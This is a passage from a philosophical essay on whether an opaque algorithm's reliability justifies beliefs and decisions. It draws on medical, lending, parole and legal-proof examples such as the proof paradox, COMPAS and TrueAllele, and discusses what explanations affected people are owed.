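Explanations may also give people an understanding of why something is true, which many philosophers distinguish from both justification and knowing that it is true. Alison Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why palliative care is right for Dave can explain the reasons in her own words, draw the conclusion from them herself, and draw a different conclusion if the reasons change. If an illness destroyed Dave's sense of taste, Susan would see at once that a main objection to chemotherapy no longer applied. A physician who knew only that a reliable algorithm had recommended palliative care would have to consult it again.

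An account can provide understanding even if it is partly inaccurate. Catherine Elgin argues that scientists understand the world partly through claims that are not strictly true, such as models of gases in which molecules take up no space. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) suggests that researchers should aim for understanding rather than explanation, partly because an account of a black box could then be useful without being true in every detail. Some philosophers require only the central claims to be true, and others don't require even that. But relaxing the truth requirement is more controversial when people want to understand why something is the case. A false story about Dave's priorities would not help Susan understand why palliative care suits him, even if it led her to the right answer.

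Supporters of the reliability view can accept that explanations provide understanding but deny that understanding bears on justification. Defenders of B's arguments partly agree. They say that a patient who takes her physician's word that a treatment won't extend her life can be as justified in believing this as the physician is, even though only the physician understands why.

Understanding also tends to make people more reliable in the long run. *Critical Engagement* argues that doctors who assess an algorithm's reasons as they would a colleague's can improve their own judgement and make more accurate decisions. A supporter of the reliability view will count this benefit too, since it is a later gain in accuracy.

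Explanations have another benefit that is harder to count as reliability. Lackey describes Matilda, an experienced cancer specialist whose patient's test results arrive on her day off. A competent colleague studies the results and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda now knows the diagnosis, but thinks Matilda is not in a position to state it to the patient as an expert, because she could not answer his questions about it. Bob is in a similar position when he recommends palliative care to Alice based on a black box's output.

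Matilda can at least go back to her colleague. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* considers the objection that doctors have always depended on people whose reasoning they can't inspect, such as a radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance. It accepts that human expertise is opaque, but argues that a colleague differs from a diagnostic algorithm in several ways, including that a colleague can be questioned and held accountable.

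### The espresso machine

Zagzebski's espresso example suggests that people value something in a belief besides reliability. A reliable espresso machine usually makes good espresso. But if two cups taste the same, the one from the reliable machine is no better than the one from a machine that rarely works. Similarly, if a belief is already true, it is hard to see why coming from a reliable process would make it better. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp any value that reliability might add.

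Suppose two clerks correctly believe that Steve will default. One relied on algorithm A and the other on a coin flip. If true belief is all that matters, the first clerk's belief is no better than the second's, although most people would say that she has something he lacks. Goldman and Erik Olsson have replied that she is more likely to form true beliefs in future, because she can use A again. That is a real advantage of her method, but not of her belief about Steve.

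The swamping problem is about what makes a belief valuable, and it doesn't show that reliability fails to justify a belief. Before anyone tastes the espresso, the machine's record is an excellent reason to expect a good cup. People who use algorithms are nearly always in this position, because they must act before they know whether the output is true.

But the problem does raise a difficulty for one argument for the reliability view, that an explanation adds nothing if the algorithm is already reliable enough. By the same reasoning, reliability would add nothing if the output were already true. If reliability matters because people don't yet know whether the output is true, an argument that helps them find out matters for the same reason. Understanding also seems to remain valuable once the truth is known. If an infallible algorithm recommended palliative care for Dave, learning why would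 not make Susan's judgement more accurate, but it would let her discuss the choice with him and recognise when his situation had changed.

### Can a justified true belief be too lucky to be knowledge?

A person can also have a justified true belief and be right by luck. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that had always kept good time until it stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so it happens to show the correct time. She is justified in believing it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows what time it is.

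Many of them have tried to say what is missing. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) mentions two proposals, safety and sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. It is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. The woman's belief is neither, because if she had looked at the clock ten minutes later, she would have formed a false belief in the same way.

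Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that opaque algorithms can put doctors in this position when the stakes are high. They hold that if safety is necessary for knowledge, a doctor may have good evidence that a system is reliable, and its prediction may be true, but he still doesn't know that the prediction is true.

Suppose a faulty update has broken a cancer algorithm in half of the hospitals that use it. One hospital has not yet installed the update because a technician was ill. A doctor there gets a correct prediction from a system with an excellent record, so he is justified in believing it. But he could easily have got a false prediction, and nothing on the screen would have looked different.

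Supporters of the reliability view have two good answers. First, their claim is about justification, and this doctor's belief is justified even if it is not knowledge. Second, the hospital could make his belief safer without explaining how the algorithm works, by running it every morning on patients whose outcomes are already known. If an update had broken the algorithm, the staff would probably find out before anyone relied on it. The doctor's problem is that he has no way to detect a malfunction, and the algorithm's opacity is only one reason for that.

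Daily tests will not catch a mistake that affects a single patient, though. Suppose someone types 30 millimetres instead of 3 for the size of a tumour. The algorithm works correctly and passes every test, but its prediction for this patient may be badly wrong. A doctor who reads an argument that cites a 30-millimetre tumour could notice the mistake by comparing the figure with the scan. Defenders of B's arguments think doctors need this kind of help to know that an output is correct, and that an account of the algorithm's workings would not be enough. But in this case, a faithful explanation that listed the tumour's recorded size would help just as much.

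## Does a high rate of correct answers justify a decision against one person?

Philosophers of law have long asked whether a court may convict someone just because he is very probably guilty. In their standard example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one prisoner refusing to join in, but nobody can tell who he is. The prosecutor picks one of the 100, Jones, at random and charges him. The probability that Jones took part is 99%, which is higher than the 90% to 95% or so that people often give when they express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a probability. Yet few people think a court may convict him on this evidence.

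Many of them would accept the word of an eyewitness who said she saw Jones hit the guard, even if such witnesses were wrong more than 1% of the time. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which the two kinds of evidence are equally strong. In one case, a bus causes harm, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody identifies the bus, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's testimony but typically won't hold the company liable on its market share alone.

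The obvious choice in the thought experiment about A and B was to accept the more reliable answer, but in these legal cases most people prefer evidence that is no more reliable than the alternative, and sometimes less reliable. If they are right, a 99% success rate may not be enough to justify a decision against one person.

However, algorithm A may differ from the evidence against Jones, because its output may depend on something about him. The 99% figure applies equally to everyone in the yard, so a program based on it would print "guilty" for all 100 prisoners. That program would be 99% reliable, but it could never identify the innocent man. Suppose instead that A analyses the blurred footage and correctly classifies 99% of attackers and 99% of bystanders. A would also be 99% reliable, but in a yard where only half the prisoners had attacked the guard, its "guilty" output would raise the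 probability that Jones was guilty from 50% to 99%.

Even this may not be enough for a conviction. An algorithm that classified prisoners by age and previous offences would also give different outputs for different people, but it would only place Jones in a smaller group. Philosophers have proposed several tests for what evidence against an individual needs besides a high probability.

### Must the evidence have a causal connection to the fact?

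In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence against a defendant must have an appropriate causal connection to what he allegedly did. A bus company's market share has no such connection to a particular accident, but a witness's testimony does, because the bus caused what she saw, and what she saw caused her to testify.

A breath test meets this requirement because alcohol in the driver's body causes the reading. An algorithm that classifies a mole from a photograph meets it if cancer has changed the mole's appearance and this change led to the output. But Steve's default is in the future, so it can't have caused the bank's algorithm to print "will default". At best, the output and the default have a common cause, such as an insecure job.

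In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) similarly distinguish diagnostic evidence, such as a trace left by a crime, from predictive evidence, such as a profile of people likely to commit it. They observe that people feel less uneasy about using diagnostic evidence against a defendant. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) adds a moral reason for treating algorithms differently. DNA and video footage are linked to a crime in ways that don't depend on unjust social conditions, and programs that match the DNA or authenticate the footage don't depend on such conditions either. A criminal record, however, may predict further crime only because the person still lives under unjust conditions, and in that case a program that relied on it would be objectionable.

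But the prisoners case is a problem for Thomson's test. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, points out that if Jones joined the attack, his participation is part of the reason the evidence shows 99 attackers and not 98. The statistic is therefore causally connected to his conduct, and a defender of Thomson would have to explain why this connection isn't an appropriate one.

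### Would the evidence have been different if the claim were false?

Enoch and colleagues consider what would have happened if the claim had been false. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, but before you hear the result, you don't know that you have lost. If you read the winning number in a newspaper and it isn't yours, you do know that you have lost, even if the chance that you have won is still one in a million because newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. The difference is that if you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, but the lottery's odds would have been the same.

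So your belief is sensitive if it comes from the newspaper, but not if it comes from the odds. The bus case is similar. If a blue bus had not caused the accident, the witness would probably not have said that one did, but the company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

To apply this test to Steve, the bank has to ask whether its algorithm would have given a different output if he had been going to repay. Suppose he would have repaid only if he had kept a steady job. The output would probably have been different if the algorithm uses his employment status, but the same if it uses only his postcode and age. The algorithm's success rate doesn't show whether its output would have changed, because a program that prints "will repay" for everyone can have a high success rate even though none of its outputs is sensitive.

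The bank can rerun the black box to find out which inputs matter. But it also needs to know how those inputs would have differed if Steve had been going to repay, which is a question about borrowers, not the algorithm.

Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that sensitivity is the wrong test for courts. Suppose the witness saw a blue bus but has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. Her testimony is not sensitive, yet a court that knows nothing about the grudge may rely on it. Now suppose looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop while one customer pays for his, and police find Joe outside with a television. The evidence against him is sensitive if he stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without one, but not if he is the customer who paid, so the court would have to know whether Joe was guilty before it could apply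 the test.

Enoch and colleagues reply that testimony can be misleading, but that even good statistical evidence is insensitive. Joe's case suggests that statistical evidence is not always insensitive.

Chiao accepts that evidence should track the truth, but thinks it is at least as reasonable to measure this over many cases. He argues that the statistic about the yard seems undiscriminating only because we ignore everyone it rules out. If the police had also suspected 9,900 innocent people in the nearby town, the rule "whoever was in the yard is guilty" would clear all of them and wrongly convict one man. Chiao admits that a rule doesn't become acceptable by clearing people whom nobody suspected. And even if the police did suspect the townspeople, the rule would still be certain to convict the innocent man in the yard, which is what troubled people in the first place.

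### Would a mistake need an explanation?

Smith says that evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim being false would need more explanation than the claim being true. A clear video of Jones hitting the guard normically supports his guilt, because if he didn't do it, something must have gone wrong, such as someone tampering with the recording. The statistic doesn't normically support his guilt, because one of the 100 prisoners had to be innocent and it might just as well be Jones. His innocence would be like ticket 72 winning a lottery with 100 tickets. The ticket's owner would be surprised, but there would be nothing special to explain, because some ticket had to win.

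Two devices with the same success rate can differ in whether an error means that something went wrong. Suppose a breath-testing device gives a wrong result 1% of the time, but only when a part has failed or the driver has just used mouthwash. The bank's algorithm is also wrong 1% of the time, because a few people repay despite having the same income, debts and payment history as people who default. A technician can look for the cause of a wrong breath test, but the bank may find that the algorithm worked exactly as its makers intended and that Steve was one of the expected 1%.

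A supporter of the reliability view can reply that this difference matters only because it helps people improve reliability. If an officer inspects the device and asks about mouthwash, the remaining chance of error falls well below 1%. The bank can't reduce the chance of error this way for Steve if the algorithm already includes everything the bank knows about him. This explains well why police should check the device, but it leaves open whether a driver may be convicted when nobody has checked it. On Smith's test, the reading supports the charge even without a check, unless there is some sign of a fault.

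*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) applies Smith's test to two programs that American courts have used. One is COMPAS, which estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge took its high estimate into account when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he had a right to an individualised sentence. An appeal judge agreed that COMPAS only compares an offender with a group of similar people, but held that the sentence was lawful because the trial judge also had information about Loomis himself.

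Schmidt and colleagues think an estimate of this kind should not support a severe sentence by itself. If someone with a high score never offends again, nothing has malfunctioned. They contrast this with a mother's report that her son has been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the police. If he suddenly stopped offending, people would want to know why, and might learn that he had found religion or a stable relationship.

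This contrast is less clear than it looks. If those facts about the son support the prediction, they should presumably still support it once someone types them into a program. Schmidt and colleagues claim only that COMPAS and similar systems don't give individualised predictions, not that software never could. COMPAS is also a poor example of a highly reliable algorithm, since it is right only about 65% of the time. Even someone who thinks that a high probability of reoffending is enough to justify a decision against a person could reject its estimates.

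The other program, TrueAllele, compares DNA samples. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a 1977 murder, and a DNA match was the only evidence connecting him to it. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start by treating each of the roughly 800,000 Black men who lived in California at the time as equally likely to be the murderer. The odds that the DNA came from Chubbs are then about two trillion to one.

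This could still seem to be a bare statistic, since an extremely unlikely coincidence needs no special explanation when it happens. Smith is pessimistic about DNA evidence for this reason. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the court should ask what best explains the match. If Chubbs left the DNA, one fact about him accounts for both the crime scene sample and the one in the police database. If he didn't, an unknown man left it and Chubbs has the same profile by an enormous coincidence. They conclude that the match normically supports his guilt.

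Their argument depends on TrueAllele's figure being right, which they assume for the sake of argument. Another company had earlier estimated that 1 in 10,000 Black people would match. At that rate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by chance, and the odds would be 80 to 1 against the DNA being Chubbs's. A match would then be no more surprising than a winning lottery ticket. So whether the output counts as evidence about an individual depends on whether the program's calculations are reliable. The defence could not test them properly because TrueAllele's maker kept the code secret.

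Many black boxes are harder to classify than either program. When a neural network wrongly labels a mole "cancerous", the photograph may have been blurred, or the mole may just have resembled many cancerous ones. Because the network is opaque, doctors often can't tell which. They can study its past mistakes to learn whether most have an identifiable cause, but a single percentage doesn't include that information. In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva also discusses exceptional cases in which purely statistical evidence does give normic support, so the test may not separate the two kinds of evidence as neatly as Smith hoped.

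### Does a conviction require knowledge?

Sarah Moss holds that a court may convict a defendant only if it knows that he is guilty. In her view, people who form beliefs about a person should consider the possibility that he is an exception to a generalisation, even a valid one. The court can't rule out that Jones is the prisoner who refused to join in, so it doesn't know that he is guilty.

A clerk who knows only that A is right 99% of the time is in the same position, because she can't rule out that Steve's case is among the 1% that A gets wrong. A convincing argument about Steve might help her rule it out. But a witness can also be mistaken, so Moss needs to explain why the court may disregard that possibility but not the possibility that Jones is an exception.

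*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) develops a similar idea for algorithms. It objects to defending harmful decisions by citing an algorithm's average accuracy, since this leaves the person affected to prove that the average doesn't apply to him. Under the proposed right, an organisation would have to show that it had paid enough attention to the individual, to the possible harm and to its own uncertainty.

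One way to do this is to accept new evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that an algorithm uses a fixed set of facts, whereas a person can also consider other facts that someone mentions. It recommends letting people submit evidence about facts the algorithm did not consider, and argues mathematically that using this evidence will, on average, not increase the number of wrong decisions and will often reduce it. The argument assumes that decision-makers use the evidence correctly, but many of the clinicians who overruled formulas made worse decisions despite having extra information.

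### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Some philosophers think a high enough probability justifies a decision against one person. Legal probabilism is a research programme that uses probability theory to analyse trials, and many of its supporters treat the standard of proof as a probability threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes legal probabilism as a minority view among legal scholars. In *Legal Probabilism* (2019), Hedden and Colyvan argue that legal standards of proof are best understood in terms of probability.

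One argument for convicting Jones assumes that a court should minimise the expected harm from its mistakes. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting all 100 prisoners would then cause 10 units of harm, from one wrongful conviction, while acquitting them all would cause 99 units, from 99 wrongful acquittals. Littlejohn (2020), in *Truth, knowledge, and the standard of proof in criminal law*, considers an argument of this type powerful but rejects its conclusion. Anyone who rejects it must either deny that the harms are comparable in this way or hold that a conviction can wrong a person because of how it was reached, however good the overall results are.

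Papineau (2019) argues in *The disvalue of knowledge* that the concept of knowledge is a relic, and that courts use statistical evidence badly because they care about knowledge. Enoch and colleagues developed the sensitivity test, but they agree that courts should not sacrifice accuracy for knowledge. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts people only on the right kind of evidence or one that is less likely to convict the innocent. They would choose the second because it is more accurate.

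This is very close to choosing algorithm A over B. But Enoch and colleagues think courts have a practical reason to distrust statistical evidence. A prisoner who expects a court to convict everyone in the yard has no legal incentive to stay out of the attack. Similarly, an algorithm that refuses loans by postcode gives Steve no incentive to pay his bills on time. This argument favours algorithms whose outputs depend on things people can control, but such an algorithm could still be opaque.

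Chiao accepts the logic of the argument but doubts that it is always decisive, because most people have moral and social reasons not to attack others whatever the courts do. He also denies that a wrongful conviction is worse if it rests on statistics. An innocent man imprisoned for years because a witness was mistaken has suffered the same wrong as one convicted on statistics, and nobody thinks he should receive less compensation. Judges rely on generalisations too. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant is unemployed and takes drugs is assuming that such people often abscond, and may never have checked whether this is true.

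Refusing to accept statistics can also hurt people who have no other evidence. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented an analysis indicating that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, because the analysis didn't show that any official had discriminated against him personally. A borrower such as Sam, who suspects that a bank's algorithm is biased, will often have only this kind of evidence.

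Some papers take intermediate positions. *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach 2023) defends probability thresholds but argues that courts need more than statistics to work out the relevant probability, because they have to consider causes. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross 2021) criticises attempts to use norms for individual inquirers to rule out statistical verdicts. Someone who is only curious about Steve can decline to form a belief, but a bank has to lend to him or refuse.

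If legal probabilism is right, an opaque algorithm could justify a decision against Steve, as long as the probability is high enough given the harm at stake and is really the probability for someone like him. The reference class problem makes the second condition hard to satisfy. An argument about his case would be useful only if it changed the probability.

Even people who reject legal probabilism can accept statistics when the decision is about risk. Chiao points out that a bail hearing is meant to establish whether a defendant is likely to abscond, not whether he will. Likewise, a bank may be justified in refusing Steve a loan if he will probably default, and a success rate is good evidence for that. Schmidt and colleagues would still object to using such evidence for a severe sentence, because a sentence is a punishment and the offender may be one who would never reoffend.

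The bank would need better evidence if it used an algorithm to accuse Steve of lying about his income, because that is a claim about something he has already done. If the algorithm based its accusation on how often people like him lie, the bank would be in the same position as the prosecutor who charged Jones. If the algorithm had instead found that the figures on Steve's form didn't match his payslips, someone would have to explain the difference.

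## What reasons are owed to the person affected?

Suppose a prisoner called Carl applies for parole. The board turns him down and tells him only that an algorithm predicts he will commit another crime, and that such predictions have been right 99% of the time. Suppose also that this figure applies to people like Carl, and that a parole board may rely on such predictions. The board is then justified in believing that Carl will reoffend. But Carl doesn't know whether the prediction depended on an old conviction or on where he grew up, whether anyone considered the course he has just finished, or what he could do differently before his next hearing.

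Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify acting on it, so Carl's complaint doesn't count against computational reliabilism. But many philosophers think the board owes him something more. They disagree about why, and about what kind of reasons it should give him.

### The physician who says "trust me"

The physician who has known his patient for thirty years, and tells her to trust his choice of treatment, is in a better position than the parole board. His patient knows that he understands what she cares about, so she has good evidence about her own case and not just a general success rate. Muralidharan and colleagues think he still wrongs her. Their argument has roughly these steps:

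1. A medical decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits her values and she can see why it does.
2. Evidence that the decision-maker is reliable gives her, at most, a reason to believe that the decision fits her values.
3. Someone can believe that a decision fits her values without seeing why it does.
4. So evidence of reliability is not enough to make the decision justifiable to her.

They defend the first step by pointing out that the best treatment depends on what the patient cares about, as it did for Dave. They also argue that patients have authority over their own bodies, which they can't exercise if someone just hands them the right answer.

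The second half of the first step is open to doubt, because some patients would rather not go into the details. If the patient had said "You know me, so you choose", she would have been using her authority, not losing it. The physician's mistake was never giving her the choice. Muralidharan and colleagues describe understanding as something patients are entitled to, and people can waive an entitlement, so perhaps physicians only have to be able to give reasons to patients who want them.

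Bob can't do even that for Alice. The algorithm may have recommended palliative care because chemotherapy would cause her severe pain, or because it wouldn't keep her alive until her granddaughter's birth. She might accept either reason. But the algorithm may have had no information about the birth, in which case she should probably reject its advice. Bob knows that its designers wanted it to maximise quality-adjusted life years, but he can't tell from this which explanation is correct.

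Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for designers to ask patients about their values first and give the answers to the algorithm. A form that covered everything a patient might care about would be too long to fill in, and a short one would leave out things like the birth of a grandchild. People's values also change with events. A patient who didn't want six more months of suffering might change her mind on hearing that her daughter was pregnant.

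They think a second algorithm could help by producing an argument Alice can disagree with, such as that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make those months moderately worse. Bob would check the medical claims, and Alice could reply that six months is exactly what she needs. Alice and Bob would then both see that the recommendation was wrong for her.

The useful part of this conversation for Alice, however, is the information about what chemotherapy would do. An opaque algorithm could provide that if it predicted her survival and side effects under each treatment, and she would only need to know that its predictions were reliable. So the argument is strong against a black box that prints "palliative care" and much weaker against one that makes predictions and leaves the choice to her. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that hospitals already use systems that recommend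 treatments, such as Watson for Oncology. They also suspect that someone should understand why a medical prediction is correct, but they don't argue for this in detail.

### The chance to answer back

Carl's complaint is that he has no way to answer the case against him. He isn't choosing a treatment, and the board's reasons for refusing him parole don't have to fit his values.

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable black box. But they argue that a decision with serious consequences for someone also needs moral justification, which requires that people can contest the decision and that somebody is accountable for it. A black box's reliability provides neither. If a risk score lengthens a prisoner's sentence, he can't contest the score with the program or enter extenuating circumstances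 into it. Smart and colleagues conclude that organisations must surround such outputs with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

This shows that reliability is not enough, but it doesn't show that anyone has to explain the output. The board could keep its black box and set up an appeal panel that heard Carl's evidence and made a new decision. But people can't answer a case they haven't heard. Suppose the output depended on a ten-year-old assault charge of which a court acquitted Carl. He has the papers to prove it, but he has no reason to bring them unless someone tells him that the charge mattered.

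The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this kind of need. According to Buijsman's summary in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), she holds that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to plan ahead under an institution's rules and, afterwards, to hold the institution to account for mistakes or unfairness. If institutions control things as important as loans and jobs, and people cannot look after their own interests without knowing how decisions are made, the institutions have to tell them.

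The right doesn't always require an explanation of the algorithm. If the bank shows Steve the data it holds about him, he can correct a wrong figure without knowing how the algorithm used it. Buijsman replies that people can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what the reasoning was. To plan ahead, Steve also needs accurate information about what will change the outcome, and a sound argument about his debts might not give him that.

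A counterfactual explanation would help the person most directly, by telling them what change would have led to a different result. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, warns that such explanations can also increase the state's power over people. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents how to get their child back, such as by keeping the house clean, giving up alcohol or moving to a new home. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even though they couldn't question the advice or see how it would make their child safer.

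Pamuk accepts that correct advice of this kind helps people get what they want. She objects that they get it by submitting to a system they can't challenge. She would rather have the government justify the system as a whole, by standards citizens have set politically. That would help the public decide whether the agency should use the algorithm, but a parent who wants her child back next month would still need to know what to do.

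### Reasons that everyone could accept

A person affected by a decision may reject the explanation for it. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that defends refusing a loan by citing its algorithm's past successes, the science behind its credit score or even divine providence. The customer could doubt any of these. If the bank's standards always determined whether a justification was good enough, giving reasons would be a formality, but if the customer's standards did, he could reject even the most careful decision.

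Binns proposes to settle such conflicts by public reason, the principle that people must be able to justify the rules they impose on each other without relying on beliefs that some citizens could reasonably reject. He borrows an example from David Estlund, in which the Pope has direct access to God's will. A state still may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because they can reasonably refuse to recognise the Pope's reliability. Goldman used an infallible Pope to test whether reliability is enough to justify a belief, while Estlund's example is about whether it is enough to justify coercion.

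An algorithm's record is different, because people of any religion can check whether the borrowers it predicted would default did so. A supporter of the reliability view could therefore say that a published and independently tested record is a public reason. That would be hard to deny for predictions, but the record can't show that the bank was right to predict defaults in the first place, or that its threshold for refusing people is fair.

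Binns accepts that an algorithm's goal sometimes matters more than how it reaches its outputs, and he thinks society can use public reason to decide whether opacity is a problem in a particular case. But if a bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, he thinks we may conclude that the bank has failed to justify the refusal.

Michael Da Silva criticised arguments of this type in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argued that public reason requires at most reasons for permitting the use of an algorithm. A health authority could meet this requirement without explaining any of a black-box algorithm's outputs, by publishing trials in which patients did better when doctors used it.

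This is a good reply for many medical uses, but less convincing in Carl's case. The board could tell him why it relies on the algorithm and that the algorithm has classified him as dangerous. In one respect this is like fining a driver for speeding, where the police need only a justified speed limit and evidence that he broke it. But the driver could have read the sign, can dispute the measurement of his speed, and knows how to avoid another fine. Carl can do none of these things if the only rule he knows is that the board keeps people in prison when the algorithm classifies them as dangerous.

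### Power that people can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the public, and only secondarily to the people they decide about. His argument is about power:

1. With rare exceptions, people may exercise power over others only if they follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
2. They meet these conditions only if the political community can find out whether they do.
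3. When they use algorithms, the community can find this out only if they can explain how their decisions are made.
4. So they must be able to explain how their decisions are made.

To support the second step, Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. He is one of the residents the town picked, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority over you.

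These explanations can be about the whole system, and the government can give them to elected representatives in private if publishing them would let people cheat. They should cover the rules the system applies, the data behind it, who authorised it, and whether small changes in the data would reverse its decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government sent thousands of demands to repay welfare benefits. Lazar reports that a court case revealed the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

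Lazar also thinks that a community governs itself less fully when it can't understand decisions made in its name. He compares it to someone who bases every choice on her horoscope and happens to do well. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. She wouldn't understand her choices even if the astrologer were right 99% of the time, so a supporter of the reliability view couldn't answer the comparison just by objecting that horoscopes are unreliable.

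Lazar therefore disagrees with people who think any sound justification is enough. He says a sound justification shows that a decision was right, but not that officials reached it properly. Muralidharan and colleagues think that if an algorithm recommends a good treatment for a bad reason, the bad reason doesn't give the patient a reason to reject the treatment. They point out that people who oppose slavery don't stop opposing it when they learn that someone else opposes it for a reason they reject.

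Each position seems right about its own example. Alice is making a choice for herself, so she can adopt a good reason as her own wherever it came from. But Carl is subject to someone else's power. If the board kept him in prison because of his race, he would have a complaint even if another board could have refused to release him for a good reason.

### The cost in accuracy

Many people would accept an unexplained decision if it was more likely to be correct. Buijsman interprets Durán and Jongsma, London, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan as relying on an outcome-based theory of fair procedure, although none of them puts it that way. He takes the theory from Rawls, on whom Loi and colleagues also rely. The theory implies that a sufficiently accurate algorithm justifies each decision based on it, even the mistaken ones.

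In his first reply, Buijsman accepts this theory and argues that outcomes depend on the people who use an algorithm as well as on the algorithm. He describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an algorithm that was right 85% of the time did worse than those with one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. So installing a more accurate algorithm doesn't always lead to more accurate decisions.

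Buijsman admits that current explanations usually do little to solve this problem. He also concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to using an opaque algorithm if it still leads to better decisions overall.

He also replies that outcomes aren't all that matters. He quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have the opportunity to be heard even if this isn't necessary to reach the right result. People care about this outside court too. A student who deserved to fail an exam could reasonably be angry if her university expelled her without letting her speak.

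Lazar gives a similar answer to people who would prefer a more effective treatment, even if it is unexplained. If accuracy were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to object to a wise and kind dictator. He thinks medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients often have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. None of this is clearly true of Carl and the parole board. The board can't observe what the prisoners it detains would have done if released, and it has reason to worry more about releasing a dangerous man than about detaining a harmless one.

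The total number of mistakes also leaves out who suffers from them. Suppose an opaque algorithm is right about 950 of 1,000 loan applicants and an explainable one is right about 900, and half of each algorithm's mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. The opaque algorithm then wrongly refuses 25 people and the explainable one 50. If explanations enable 40 of those 50 to win an appeal, and nobody else wins one, the explainable algorithm leaves 10 people wrongly refused, fewer than the opaque one, even though it still makes more mistakes in total (60 rather than 50).

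| | Opaque algorithm | Explainable algorithm, after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants wrongly refused | 25 | 10 |
| Loans to people who will default | 25 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 60 |

The bank would make fewer mistakes with the opaque algorithm, but good applicants would do better with the explainable one. If the bank had to raise interest rates to cover the extra defaults, other borrowers would bear part of the cost. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, because the accuracy of the algorithms doesn't settle it.

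### Do people explain themselves any better?

Another objection is that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A parole board member may refuse Carl parole out of dislike for his manner, and then sincerely give a different reason. If Carl can't know the real reason a human board refused him, it seems unfair to demand that he be able to know an algorithm's.

Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing anyone's private thoughts. A board can report what procedure it followed, what evidence it considered and whether it treated similar prisoners alike. He thinks organisations can already do the same for decisions that involve algorithms. This answers the charge of a double standard, but it also limits how much disclosure his argument can support. If institutions don't have to reveal a board member's private motives, it is not obvious that they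 have to reveal every step inside a neural network.

Buijsman adds that even an imperfect human explanation is useful, because other people can assess the reasons in it. On this view, an argument like those that accompany B's answers could give Carl some of what he is owed. It would at least tell him what he had to rebut, provided the board would release him if he succeeded.

### Which decisions need reasons?

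Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks it is a mistake to demand that algorithms be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. Similarly, a bank's algorithm can flag a card payment as suspicious without giving a reason, because the customer can confirm that she made it.

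Robbins thinks that when a decision needs explaining, a good record isn't enough. Suppose the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and a nurse asks why. It would be absurd to reply that leaving it there was good because the best surgeon decided to. Robbins wants to know which considerations led to a decision, so that someone can judge whether they justify it. But he thinks this explanation should go to the person using the algorithm, who has the expertise to assess it and can overrule the output.

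He also argues that an explanation is useful only to people who know which considerations are acceptable. Those people, he says, could write the considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that opaque algorithms should not make decisions that require explanations.

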